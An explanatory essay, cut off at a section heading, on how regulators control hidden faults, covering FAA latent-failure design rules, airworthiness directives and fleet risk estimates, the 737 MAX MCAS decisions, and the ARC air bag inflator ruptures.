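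The Quality Management System Regulation took effect on 2 February 2026. According to the FDA, it incorporates the international standard ISO 13485:2016 by reference and introduces a new inspection procedure. The trade guide MedDeviceGuide identifies clause 7.5.6 of the standard as the main requirement for process validation now. The clause covers output that the manufacturer cannot or does not verify, so that deficiencies appear only once the product is in use, which is close to a definition of a hidden fault. In *Harmony and Me*, the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory considers the standard's requirements as a whole substantially similar to the old ones.

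### Can validation become paperwork?

A manufacturer can have many signed procedures and still make a bad product. In 2010 the FDA dealt with a device maker that admitted it had not followed its approved validation protocol for certain lots, according to correspondence that the consultant Christopher Joseph Devine reproduces. Inspectors can catch such a lapse by comparing the records with the protocol, but they can't tell from that comparison whether the protocol was any good.

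A proper validation study makes empty compliance harder. *Understanding Process Validation Requirements for Orthopedic Products*, in the trade magazine BONEZONE, describes a written protocol, approved in advance, that defines a pass. If the criterion is a measurement, the protocol has to state the value that separates a pass from a failure. Healthcare Packaging reports that, under the 2026 regulation, the documents must also reflect what the factory really does and contain clear evidence that the process is effective.

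How much it helps to check a process depends on whether anyone has tied that process to the outcome. A steriliser passes its test because spores died in it, so a firm whose steriliser is too cold will find living spores on its test strips, however good its written protocol. Safety-critical software has no equivalent test. Under the avionics standard DO-178C, a developer must meet 71 objectives for the most critical software and 26 for the least critical, as Rushby and colleagues report, but Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence that practices of this kind make dangerous failures less likely. They warned against falling back on compliance schemes that give firms little incentive to learn. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" about a program later turned out to be false.

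## What do aircraft design rules demand for hidden failures?

The target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is an average over all aircraft of a type. A few may be in far greater danger than the rest, because one more failure may be enough to crash an aircraft that already has a hidden fault. Until 2024, American design rules limited the average risk but set no general limit on the risk to an aircraft with a hidden fault.

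In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with undetected contamination in a valve that controlled a thrust reverser, the device that directs an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal for a new design rule, a short circuit then combined with the contamination to deploy the reverser in flight, and the crash killed 223 people.

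### What the old rules left out

The FAA's final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024 and applies to new designs of airliners and other large aeroplanes. It addresses two gaps. Previously, a manufacturer could obtain a certificate for an aircraft in which a latent failure, combined with another failure, could cause a hazardous or catastrophic accident. There was also no regulation requiring manufacturers to specify inspections for such failures, although they usually did.

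The criteria dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were much less interconnected. In the 1990s the FAA asked several advisory groups to review them. Two groups studied the Lauda Air crash of 1991 and the 1994 crash of a USAir Boeing 737 near Pittsburgh, which a rudder malfunction probably caused. All the groups dealt with latent failures, but their criteria differed from one system to another. In 2006 the FAA asked a new group for a single set for all systems, and the group reported in May 2010. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the group's recommendations in January 2020. The FAA proposed its own rule in December 2022 and issued the final version in August 2024.

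The FAA relied on defect reports as well as accidents. Airlines and repair shops must report defects they discover, and some of their reports described latent failures found before a second failure could make them catastrophic. One was a dead control switch for an engine fire extinguisher. Others were a failed brake and a failed position sensor in the systems that give the wings extra lift. The FAA concluded that such cases would recur unless the design standards changed. The reports show that such faults exist and how each could kill, but not how common they are.

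### Why the average is not enough

The new rule adds limits on specific risk, the risk once a latent failure is present.

Suppose a crash requires two independent failures. One is latent, and at any time one aircraft in a million has it. The other is active, meaning it takes effect immediately, and it happens once in 1,000 flight hours. The average chance of a crash is one in a billion per flight hour, so the design meets the target. But an aircraft that already has the latent failure has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing every hour, or about 1 per cent on a ten-hour flight.

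It is not obvious that a regulator should care about this. Passengers don't know which aircraft has the fault, so before boarding they face the same one-in-a-billion risk per hour as on any other design that just meets the target. If the figures are right, limiting the average risk is enough to limit the expected number of deaths.

The figures may be wrong, and the most extreme ones are the hardest to check. By the rule of three, supporting the claim that only one aircraft in a million has the fault would take three million inspections that don't find it. If one in 1,000 has it, the average risk is a thousand times the target, and a fleet that flies a million hours a year will lose about one aircraft a year. A design with less extreme figures for both failures is easier to verify.

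### Eliminate the failure, or shorten its life

Section 25.1309(b)(4) of the design standards now requires manufacturers to eliminate every "significant latent failure" as far as practical and, where that is impractical, to minimise how long the failure can stay hidden. The FAA defines a significant latent failure as one that, together with one or more specific failures or events, would have a hazardous or catastrophic result. A catastrophic result means multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and a hazardous one includes serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people.

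Eliminating a latent failure often means making it evident. In its guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to start with reliable monitors that alert the crew. Where monitors are impractical, the next choice is a check by the pilots or an automatic self-test at startup. Scheduled inspections at long intervals come last, and the FAA calls periodic checks undesirable as a substitute for practical monitoring.

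A monitor can fail too, so if a system failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the probability of that failure and a failed warning occurring together must meet the one-in-a-billion target. Manufacturers also have to assess false alarms.

### Stricter limits when two failures are enough

Section 25.1309(b)(5) adds requirements for any catastrophe that can result from two failures, where either could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show all of the following:

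- It is impractical to add more fault tolerance, such as a monitor or another backup.
- Once any one latent failure is present, the average probability that later active failures will cause the catastrophe is "remote", which in numbers means about one in 100,000 per flight hour or less. This is the residual-risk limit.
- The probabilities of the latent failures that can combine with each active failure add up to no more than one in 1,000. This is the latency limit.

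After the Lauda Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to fit a third lock to the thrust reverser, so that three failures rather than two had to coincide for it to deploy in flight. The FAA's design rule calls this kind of protection "fault tolerance". EASA's version of the rule, CS 25.1309, refers to "redundancy" instead. The FAA chose the broader term to avoid prescribing a particular kind of design.

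Every design in the following table has an average risk of one in a billion per hour. The table assumes that further fault tolerance is impractical.

| Chance that the latent failure is present | Active failures per flight hour | Result under (b)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Breaks the residual-risk limit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Allowed |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Allowed |
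| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000,000 | Breaks the latency limit |

The design in the top row exceeds the residual-risk limit a hundredfold. More frequent inspections can't make it acceptable, because the limit applies to an aircraft that already has the latent failure. The designer has to make the active failure rarer or add another safeguard. In the bottom row, an aircraft with the latent failure is only modestly dangerous, but about ten aircraft in a fleet of 1,000 would have it at any time. More frequent inspections can solve that problem.

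Suppose the latent failure occurs once in a million hours and the active one once in ten million. Under the formula for average risk, mechanics could inspect the part every 20,000 hours. If the manufacturer calculates the latent probability as the failure rate times the exposure time, the latency limit reduces the interval to 1,000 hours. The airline then has to inspect twenty times as often, although the design already met the average target. The average risk also falls twentyfold, and the manufacturer relies less on its estimate that the active failure occurs only once in ten million hours.

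The latency limit applies to the sum of the latent failures' probabilities so that manufacturers cannot satisfy it one part at a time. A short circuit might, for example, cause a crash in combination with any of five latent failures, each with a probability of one in 2,000. Each failure would meet the limit on its own, but their probabilities add up to one in 400, which exceeds it.

### Failures that the calculation does not cover

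All these multiplications assume that the failures are independent, which the earlier example of two valves with shared faults showed to be dangerous. The FAA's guidance therefore counts a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent of each other. A single failure must never be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If the same corrosion could disable both a part and its backup, the manufacturer can't claim a tiny probability of losing both and has to change the design.

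The one-in-1,000 limit does not cover mistakes by designers and programmers. The guidance calls these errors, which can cause failures but do not count as failures themselves. Exhaustive testing may reveal errors in simple systems but may be impossible for complex or highly integrated ones. For those, the FAA accepts a disciplined development process instead, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. The latency limit is therefore a precedent for controlling parts that break unnoticed, but a much weaker one for controlling a programming fault present in every aircraft from its first flight.

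The FAA has also stopped relying on estimates of how likely a flight control is to jam. Ice, corrosion or a loose object can jam a control, and the FAA says manufacturers have generally been unable to show that such jams are improbable enough. The rule now requires them to assume that the jam happens and show that the aircraft can still fly and land. With the control jammed, the combined probability of any further failures that could prevent a safe landing must be at most one in 1,000. For a jam immediately before touchdown, when the crew would have no time to recover, the manufacturer instead has to minimise the risk as far as practical.

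The rule for thrust reversers has moved in the opposite direction, towards more use of probability. The old rule required an aircraft to stay controllable if a reverser deployed in flight, but the Lauda Air crash showed that the rule had not achieved this. Manufacturers may now instead show that in-flight deployment is extremely improbable, assuming it would destroy the aircraft. Air Tech Consulting objected, citing what it said were three in-flight deployments in the previous twelve months. The FAA answered that no reverser had deployed and that each incident was either a false warning or a failure of the primary lock, in which the reverser door moved slightly but the secondary lock held.

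When the primary lock fails and the backup holds, that is evidence that the backup works, but it also shows how much depends on the backup. In June 2023, after the comment period had closed, a reverser did deploy in flight on a FedEx MD-11. The FAA notes that the company had shown that this aircraft was controllable in some flight conditions and had relied on reliability analysis only for the rest.

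### The dispute over one in 1,000

The 2022 proposal was stricter than the final rule. If a manufacturer couldn't practically eliminate a significant latent failure, it would have had to keep the failure's probability between inspections to one in 1,000 or less, unless this too was impractical. The limit would have applied regardless of how many failures had to combine to cause a disaster.

Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that this could force redesigns of systems that regulators had long accepted. Suppose a catastrophe requires three latent failures, each with a probability of one in 100, and an active failure that occurs once in 100,000 hours. The chance of all four coinciding is one in 100 billion per hour, a hundred times lower than the target. The manufacturer would still have had to reduce each latent probability tenfold or persuade the FAA that doing so was impractical.

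The Brazilian and Canadian regulators and the manufacturer Bombardier asked the FAA to drop the one-in-1,000 limit and match the European rule. EASA asked the FAA to explain the difference. The FAA agreed to change the rule, noting that the 2010 report had recommended the limit only for combinations of two failures. The limit remains law for those combinations, but the FAA moved it into guidance for other significant latent failures. Under that guidance, a manufacturer can show that it has minimised the time a failure stays hidden by meeting the limit or by showing that the failure cannot remain latent for more than one flight.

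Manufacturers can also argue that the figure is impractical. The FAA's example is an inspection so complex or invasive that doing it between flights would increase the risk of a maintenance mistake. It may then be safer to inspect less often, in a proper maintenance facility.

Garmin also obtained an exemption that the European rule lacks. Section 25.1309(b)(4) does not apply if the system would meet the average limits for catastrophic and hazardous failures even with the latent failure present. In the example with four failures, assuming one latent failure has happened raises the risk to one in a billion per hour, which still meets the target. The FAA expects no significant difference from European practice, because a manufacturer who uses the exemption has to make the pessimistic assumption that the latent failure is present.

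The exemption never covers two failures that are catastrophic together. Once one has happened, the other is enough to cause the crash, and the rule bans catastrophic single failures. The boundary is sensible because a hidden fault needs special control only if the aircraft would not be safe enough with the fault present. Some combinations of three or more failures also fall outside the exemption, and the law no longer sets a numerical limit for those. How briefly a fault must stay hidden in these cases depends on what the FAA accepts as practical.

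### How an inspection becomes compulsory

Section 25.1309(e) requires manufacturers to establish certification maintenance requirements, the compulsory inspections that keep a design within its safety limits. If the safety analysis shows that a design meets those limits only when someone checks a part at a certain interval, that check becomes a candidate. A committee of experts then decides which candidates become requirements. The manufacturer lists these in the Airworthiness Limitations section of the aircraft's maintenance instructions. American operating rules forbid airlines to fly an aircraft that doesn't comply with that section unless the FAA has approved an alternative.

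The FAA added the words "as necessary" at the Brazilian regulator's request, to clarify that not every failure condition needs such an inspection. It rejected requests from Boeing and others to limit the inspections to catastrophic and hazardous failures, because a less severe failure may also need one if the task appears nowhere else in the maintenance instructions. Airbus wanted the rule to refer to detecting failures rather than preventing them, because mechanics can find a latent failure only after it has happened. The FAA kept "prevent" because the purpose is to find the latent failure before another failure combines with it.

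For decades the FAA had recommended these inspections in guidance without requiring them. In 2011, a task force of government and industry identified this as a gap and recommended making the inspections mandatory because they were critical to safety.

The FAA illustrates their importance with Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed off California in January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. A screw mechanism that moved the horizontal stabiliser had worn out for lack of lubrication. The National Transportation Safety Board criticised the airline for extending the intervals between lubrications and between wear checks, and the FAA for approving the extensions. A compulsory interval is useful in such a case only if the regulator resists pressure to lengthen it and mechanics do the work properly.

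Safety analysts largely assume that required work is done properly. The FAA doesn't consider it feasible to calculate the probability of maintenance mistakes. Analysts may assume that people carry out a required action successfully if it seems reasonable and doesn't create an excessive workload. Engineers, mechanics and human-factors specialists are supposed to review that assumption, but analysts don't turn their judgement into a figure for imperfect coverage in the calculation.

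### What the rule costs

The FAA estimates that the rule costs manufacturers little or nothing, because they already have to meet nearly identical European requirements to sell their aircraft in Europe. Most of the provisions were also established practice. The FAA had applied many of them to individual aircraft designs for about 15 years before the proposal, by accepting them as equivalent to the old rules or by imposing special conditions. The FAA cites the saving from having one set of requirements instead of two as the benefit of the provisions on latent failures and compulsory inspections.

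Garmin asked whether the FAA had justified the cost of specific-risk limits for systems that had never faced them, and argued that the existing American rule was the right baseline for most systems. The FAA replied that the European rule was the right baseline because it was already in force. This is a reasonable way to estimate the extra cost of the new American rule, but it doesn't show whether the limits themselves are worth their cost. Without the European rule, the FAA would have had to compare the cost of redesigns and additional inspections with the accidents they prevent.

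The appeal to established practice also weakens one premise of the general argument for mandatory checks, that too few companies would perform them without being required to. Manufacturers already eliminated latent failures where practical and specified inspections for many of the rest, though they did so under a regulator that could refuse to certify their aircraft. For them, the new rule mainly makes these precautions consistent, and it prevents a future manufacturer from treating them as optional. The rule leaves aircraft already in service largely unaffected, so the FAA still has to order an inspection separately when someone discovers a hidden fault in one of them.

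## When has one event been enough to order checks on a whole fleet?

The FAA can respond to a hidden fault in an aircraft type already in service by issuing an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or limit the use of all aircraft or parts of that type. It sometimes does so after a single accident or incident.

### A legal test without a failure rate

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *When does FAA issue airworthiness directives?*, the FAA must find, before issuing a directive, both that a product has an unsafe condition and that this condition is "likely to exist or develop" in others built to the same design.

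Neither part mentions a failure rate, a number of accidents or a cost. The word "likely" applies to the defect, so the FAA has to find that other aircraft probably have the condition or will develop it, but not that any of them will probably crash. One event can therefore be enough if engineers know that the design caused it. The word "develop" allows the FAA to act on fatigue cracks before they form.

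The test addresses two premises of the general argument for a mandatory check, that the harm is severe and that many units may share the fault. It doesn't establish whether a check with useful coverage exists, or define what makes a condition unsafe. The FAA decides which conditions are unsafe case by case, with the help of risk estimates.

### How the FAA estimates the risk to a fleet

The National Research Council's *Improving the Continued Airworthiness of Civil Aircraft* (1998) found that this process lacked a widely accepted method of risk analysis. The FAA later developed one for airliners, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), and issued a handbook for it in 2011. The FAA opened a draft revision for comment in March 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025).

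In the draft, the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, engineers calculate what would happen over the remaining life of the fleet if nobody had to correct the fault. For a fault that occurs at a constant rate, the formula is:

expected deaths = occurrences per flight hour × flight hours remaining × chance that an occurrence causes an accident × share of occupants killed × number of occupants

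Suppose 1,000 aircraft will each fly eight hours a day for another 20 years, or about 58 million hours in total. Suppose also that a fault occurs once in a million hours, one occurrence in 1,000 causes an accident, and each accident kills 80 per cent of the 150 people aboard. On average, the fleet will have about 58 occurrences, 0.06 accidents and seven deaths. This exceeds the guideline of three deaths, so the FAA would normally treat the fault as a safety issue, although the most likely number of accidents is zero.

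For aircraft carrying fewer than 150 people, the FAA counts "weighted events" instead of deaths. An accident that kills everyone aboard counts as one event. The guideline calls for action at 0.02 events, or about a one-in-50 chance of one such accident over several decades.

Engineers also calculate the individual risk, which is the chance per flight hour that a given person aboard will die. In the example it is less than one in a billion, far below the guideline of one in ten million. Individual risk helps engineers find large dangers on a few aircraft, in addition to the small dangers spread over many that they find from fleet risk. If some flights are more dangerous than average, the FAA allows engineers to calculate the individual risk for those flights alone. Similarly, its design rules now limit the risk on an aircraft that already has a latent failure.

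| What engineers estimate | Guideline in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Deaths over the fleet's remaining life, without a mandatory fix | 3 |
| Individual risk per flight hour, without a mandatory fix | 1 in 10 million |
| Deaths before the fix is complete | 3, or 1 if the aim is to prevent a second catastrophic airliner accident |
| Individual risk per flight hour before the fix is complete: consider urgent action | 1 in 1 million |
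| Individual risk per flight hour before the fix is complete: stop carrying passengers | 1 in 100,000 |

The FAA uses the third row to determine how long it can take. At 0.35 expected deaths a year, the fleet in the example would reach three in about eight and a half years.

A hidden fault can make an accident worse without causing it. The FAA's example is an emergency exit that will not open. Engineers count only the deaths that a working exit would have prevented.

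For parts that wear out, the formula includes the probability that nobody detects the defect before it leads to an accident or an obvious major failure. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) calls this the non-detection probability. The FAA wants engineers to allow for chance discoveries as well as planned inspections, and says the probability is generally very small for structural cracks. Expected deaths are proportional to this probability, so if engineers assume that one crack in 1,000 will go undetected when the true figure is one in 100, they will underestimate the deaths tenfold. Experience with earlier cracks is a poor guide to a new kind that existing inspections were not designed to find.

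The FAA does not have to act on the guideline values. A review board decides whether to act, and it considers how much confidence to place in the figures. The method applies only to the aircraft and its systems. For engines, an FAA policy statement refers engineers to separate guidance.

### Cracks too small to find

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost 18 feet of its cabin roof in flight, and one of the 95 people aboard died. *Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) reports that the aircraft had made 89,680 flights, and that one passenger had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded but had not mentioned it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage.

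Pressurising the cabin on every flight stretches the aircraft's skin, and over the years this causes cracks. Airlines normally control them by inspecting often enough to find a crack before it becomes dangerous. This works for a single crack that grows slowly, but it can fail when many tiny cracks form along a row of rivets. Each may be too small to find until they join up, and the structure can then break before the next inspection. Engineers call such cracking widespread fatigue damage. It may be detectable for only a very short time, even though it has been developing for decades.

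After 1988 the FAA issued about 100 directives on such damage and changed the design rules. Its *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) requires manufacturers of new types to show, with evidence from full-scale fatigue tests, that widespread damage will not occur within the aircraft's intended service life. One critic objected that such tests had never predicted the widespread damage that later appeared in service. The FAA disagreed and called the tests indispensable, but it accepted that even testing for two lifetimes could not rule out such damage, because no test reproduces the exact construction and history of every aircraft.

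The 1998 rule also covered when the first inspection was due. The FAA had proposed to base this on how long a crack would take to become dangerous if it grew from an undetected manufacturing flaw. Manufacturers and others objected that applying this to every structure would greatly increase inspection costs with little safety benefit. The FAA limited the requirement to structures where one failure could be fatal, or where nobody could show that mechanics would find a partial failure in time.

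Aircraft already in service needed a separate rule, which the FAA published in November 2010. It covered 4,198 aircraft registered in the United States. Manufacturers had to set a limit, in flights or flight hours, up to which the evidence showed that widespread damage would not occur. They had between 18 months and five years to do this, and airlines then had another two and a half to six years to comply. The FAA estimated the cost at $3.6 million, or about $860 per aircraft, and the benefit at $4.8 million.

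Some airlines and industry bodies argued that the rule was unnecessary because the Aloha accident was the last major one in the United States attributed to widespread fatigue damage, and the NTSB had considered the damage only a contributing factor. The 22 years without a comparable airline accident support this objection less than they seem to, because the directives had already removed some of the danger. The fleet was also ageing, with a significant number of aircraft beyond their planned service life, and past experience came largely from younger aircraft than those the rule was meant to protect.

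There was also direct evidence of hidden damage. The FAA cited about a dozen cases, several of which Werfelman lists. In 1998 mechanics found two cracks growing from under a joint on a Boeing 727, and when they took the joint apart they found a hidden crack 20 inches long. In 2005 workers noticed missing fasteners on a Boeing 747, and an inspection then revealed a severed fuselage frame. Two firefighting aircraft lost wings in flight, in 1994 and 2002. The FAA described many of the discoveries as "fortuitous", since workers had made some of them while stripping paint or looking into something else.

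### Contaminated metal in jet engines

Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, an engine used on many Airbus A320neo aircraft, needed a far more expensive inspection. Pratt & Whitney makes some of the engine's spinning disks from compressed nickel powder. Contamination in the powder can start a crack inside a disk, and if the disk breaks at full speed, its fragments can pierce the engine casing.

Two failures preceded the main inspections. In March 2020 a turbine disk broke apart in an older type of engine on an Airbus A321. In December 2022 a compressor rotor in a geared turbofan failed during take-off, and the crew stopped the aircraft. The manufacturer traced the second failure to contaminated powder and concluded that other parts from certain production periods could fail much earlier than it had calculated. In August 2023 the FAA ordered ultrasonic inspections of turbine parts in some geared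 turbofans, and the manufacturer extended the programme to many more. Ultrasound can reveal a crack inside a disk that looks undamaged from the outside.

In September 2023 Pratt & Whitney's parent company, RTX, told investors that by the end of 2026 airlines would have to remove 600 to 700 more engines than planned. It expected an average of 350 aircraft to be out of service from 2024 to 2026, and put the total cost to itself and its partners at $6 billion to $7 billion, or around $10 million for each additional removal.

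The number of defects found is less clear than the cost. If one removed engine in 100 had a defective disk, each defect found would have cost about $1 billion. Whether that is too much depends on how many of the defective disks would have broken, and how many of those failures would have brought down an aircraft.

### What the yield of an inspection can show

The yield is the share of inspected units in which mechanics find the fault. It is evidence of how common the fault is, but not of how likely the fault is to cause an accident. In the fleet of 1,000 aircraft, about 29 faults would have accumulated unnoticed after ten years, and a thorough inspection should find roughly that many. The chance of an accident over the next 20 years would still be only about 6 per cent. Regulators can therefore use an inspection programme to check their estimates long before any accident happens.

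Finding the fault in many aircraft supports the order, because it confirms that the fault was common even though it had caused few accidents. If mechanics found few or no faults in those 1,000 aircraft, the engineers might have greatly overestimated how often the fault occurs, or the inspection might miss it.

The Boeing 727 joint shows how to tell the two apart. Two cracks were visible on the surface, and dismantling the joint revealed a much larger one. Engineers can estimate how much the ordinary inspection misses by dismantling a sample of units that have passed it. The FAA's list of fatigue damage is less useful for judging how common the problem was, because it records only the damage found and not how many aircraft mechanics examined and found sound.

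### A software order after one upset

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down without any command from the pilots. At least 15 people were hurt, and the crew diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer running a recent version of its software.

On 28 November, Airbus announced that about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320-family fleet, needed a change. EASA issued an emergency directive the same day, requiring airlines to make the change before carrying passengers again. On most aircraft, technicians could restore the previous software in a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the change.

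Airlines were not looking for defective units, so the order had no yield to measure. Every computer with the affected software had the same weakness, and an inspection on the ground would probably have found nothing because the corrupted data might exist only for a moment. The legal reasoning was also simple, since there was little doubt that the other aircraft shared the problem once engineers had traced the upset to the software. The order's value therefore depended on whether Airbus had identified the right cause, and the number of aircraft changed does not show whether it had.

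Airlines cancelled flights and paid mechanics overtime, but the disruption was mostly over within days. A regulator can act on one event much more easily when the remedy is quick.

### The 737 MAX after its first crash

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the aircraft crashed off Indonesia. Every MAX had had this weakness since its first flight, but it showed only when a sensor failed.

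The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. According to a background paper by the U.S. House of Representatives (2019), the directive identified existing procedures for crews to use if the nose went down without their command. It did not require airlines to inspect or repair anything. The FAA had already decided that the permanent fix would be a design change, which it expected Boeing to have ready by July 2019.

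FlightGlobal dates the FAA's formal risk analysis to 3 December, almost four weeks after the directive. The House Transportation Committee, which investigated the crashes, reports that even with the directive in force, the FAA expected more than 15 fatal crashes if nobody corrected the software. The estimate covered 30 years and an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* puts the expected deaths at 2,921, almost 1,000 times the guideline of three.

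But the aircraft kept flying, and by March 2019 Boeing's deliveries had increased the fleet by nearly 150, to 387. On 10 March an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after the same software activated, bringing the total deaths to 346.

The FAA did not necessarily ignore its own forecast, because most of the 15 crashes would have happened years later, to aircraft that Boeing had not yet built. The forecast showed that the software needed a permanent correction, which the FAA already intended to require. Whether the existing aircraft could fly until July 2019 was a separate question.

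A rough calculation shows how 15.4 crashes could look acceptable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for the full 30 years, there would be one crash in about 9,350 aircraft-years. The first crash actually came after at most 340 aircraft-years, since the type had been in service for 17 months and Boeing had delivered about 240 aircraft. The following table assumes that each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and that 387 of them fly during the seven months before the expected fix.

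| | FAA's estimate | Record up to the first crash |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft-years per crash | 9,350 | At most 340 |
| Risk of a crash per flight hour | 1 in 28 million | At least 1 in 1 million |
| Crashes expected before the fix | 0.024 | At least 0.66 |

By the FAA's estimate, the risk per hour was far below the level at which passenger flights should stop under the 2025 draft. The chance of a second crash before the fix was only about 2 per cent, but that meant 4.6 expected deaths, above both the draft's guideline of three for a repair period and the stricter value of one for preventing a second catastrophic accident.

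Based on the record up to the first crash, the chance of another before July was about even. A rate calculated because a crash has just happened tends to be too high, and a single crash is compatible with a wide range of rates. But the FAA's figure could be right only if the first crash was very bad luck or the directive had made the aircraft more than 25 times safer.

The directive could help only if pilots followed it correctly under pressure. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would, which meant reacting within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). If one crew in ten had failed instead of one in 100, the estimated risk would have been ten times higher. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had asked several FAA pilots for a similar probability for a different analysis. Their answers varied hugely, so he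 chose an average figure of one in 100.

FAA officials later gave several reasons for letting the aircraft fly. Aerospace America reports that FAA head Steve Dickson defended the decision at a hearing in December 2019, citing the emergency directive. Dickson also said that the FAA had not known the root cause of the accident. The House Transportation Committee rejects this explanation because Dickson later wrote that the FAA had decided to require a change to MCAS when it issued the directive. Ali Bahrami, the official in charge of aviation safety, told the Committee's staff that the FAA relies on pilots, as part of the system, to do certain things. In February 2019, he and his colleagues had told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off".

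After the second 737 MAX crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis of the risk to the fleet. Sawt Beirut's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* reports that the estimated risk was more than 13 times the guideline. The Week's *FAA overruled engineers to let Boeing 737 Max keep flying, report alleges* gives a 25 per cent chance of another accident within 60 days. These figures agree if the guideline was 0.02 weighted events, since 13 times 0.02 is 0.26. Managers had not reviewed the analysis because it lacked detailed flight data. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash and later than other major regulators. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, the Department of Transportation's review concluded that the FAA had waited for better data and had not overridden internal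 recommendations, although The Week's headline suggests that managers overruled their engineers.

The emergency directive cost airlines almost nothing, while by January 2020 Boeing had put the cost of the grounding at more than $18 billion. That difference helps explain why a regulator would prefer to rely on pilots, but it doesn't justify relying on an untested assumption about how they would perform. The FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that in November 2020 the agency issued a directive requiring the correction.

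The National Academies found that the FAA had no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in a TARAM result should affect a decision, and only one recognised expert in the method. FAA managers declined to discuss the 737 MAX analysis with the National Academies. According to HSToday, a later review by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General recommended that the FAA document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and check whether the guideline values still meet its needs. The FAA agreed with both recommendations.

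The 2025 draft recommends recalculating the risk with high and low values for uncertain inputs, such as human reliability. But the FAA also tells engineers not to use deliberately cautious estimates, because these could divert resources to problems that are not dangerous. That is reasonable when engineers are ranking many faults on good data. But after a first crash from a cause shared across the fleet, an error in the main assumption can lead to hundreds of deaths before more data arrive.

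The most useful check for the MAX would have been to test in a simulator whether ordinary crews could respond in time. One of Boeing's own pilots had already reacted too slowly in a simulator and called the outcome "catastrophic". The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA or the airlines.

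## How many failures are enough when millions of units are in use?

A large aircraft fleet numbers a few thousand, and investigators study every crash. One car part may be in tens of millions of vehicles, most of which will never need it to work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, spent more than nine years on such a part, an air bag inflator designed by ARC Automotive of Tennessee.

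An inflator is the metal canister that fills an air bag with gas. Between 2009 and 2023, seven inflators made by ARC burst in American cars, killing one person and injuring at least seven. Carmakers had installed about 51 million ARC inflators in 49 million vehicles. NHTSA wanted all of them recalled, but ARC called the seven ruptures "random 'one-off' manufacturing anomalies". NHTSA set out its evidence in the Federal Register (August 2024).

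### How weld debris can burst an inflator

In a crash, an electrical signal ignites propellant inside the inflator. The burning propellant drives stored compressed gas through a hollow tube in the centre of the canister and out of a single hole at the top. If something blocks the hole, pressure builds until the canister bursts. The tube typically stretches, splits in two and shoots out through the air bag.

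ARC joined the parts by friction welding. A machine spins one part against another until the metal melts, then stops spinning and presses the two together. This squeezes out surplus metal, called weld flash. ARC put a pin through the gas hole during welding to keep the flash out, then removed the pin. If flash gets past the pin, or a piece of the pin breaks off, the debris can block the hole when the air bag fires years later. A weld may also be too weak to hold the normal pressure.

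The inflator is sealed and needs no maintenance, so the car's owner has no reason to look at it. NHTSA says the only way to learn which inflators will burst is to fire them. Inflators in cars still in use therefore can't be tested for the fault, and a recall would mean replacing all of them instead of inspecting them.

The Federal Register notice describes the seven American ruptures in detail.

| Date and place | Vehicle | ARC plant | Evidence |
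|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009, Ohio | 2002 Chrysler Town & Country | Knoxville, Tennessee | Hole blocked; ARC suspected a piece of the pin |
| April 2014, New Mexico | 2004 Kia Optima | Knoxville, Tennessee | Hole clear afterwards, but debris in the air bag was large enough to block it |
| September 2017, Pennsylvania | 2011 Chevrolet Malibu | Reynosa, Mexico | Weak weld; the tube did not stretch or split |
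| August 2021, Michigan | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa, Mexico | Excess pressure; no blockage on X-rays; driver killed |
| October 2021, Kentucky | 2015 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa, Mexico | Material in the hole; General Motors (GM) suggested headrest fabric |
| December 2021, California | 2016 Audi A3 | Reynosa, Mexico | Excess pressure; nobody recovered the top of the tube |
| March 2023, Michigan | 2017 Chevrolet Traverse | Reynosa, Mexico | Hole completely blocked |

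Excess pressure burst six of the seven inflators. A blocked hole is the obvious explanation, though investigators saw material in the hole in only three cases, and in two of those a manufacturer proposed a source other than weld flash. NHTSA replies that the force of a rupture can knock a blockage loose. The factory evidence is stronger. A group of manufacturers studied 14 passenger-side inflators that had burst when ARC fired samples from its production batches. They found that all 14 had burst from excess pressure and showed signs of a blocked hole.

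### Seven out of how many?

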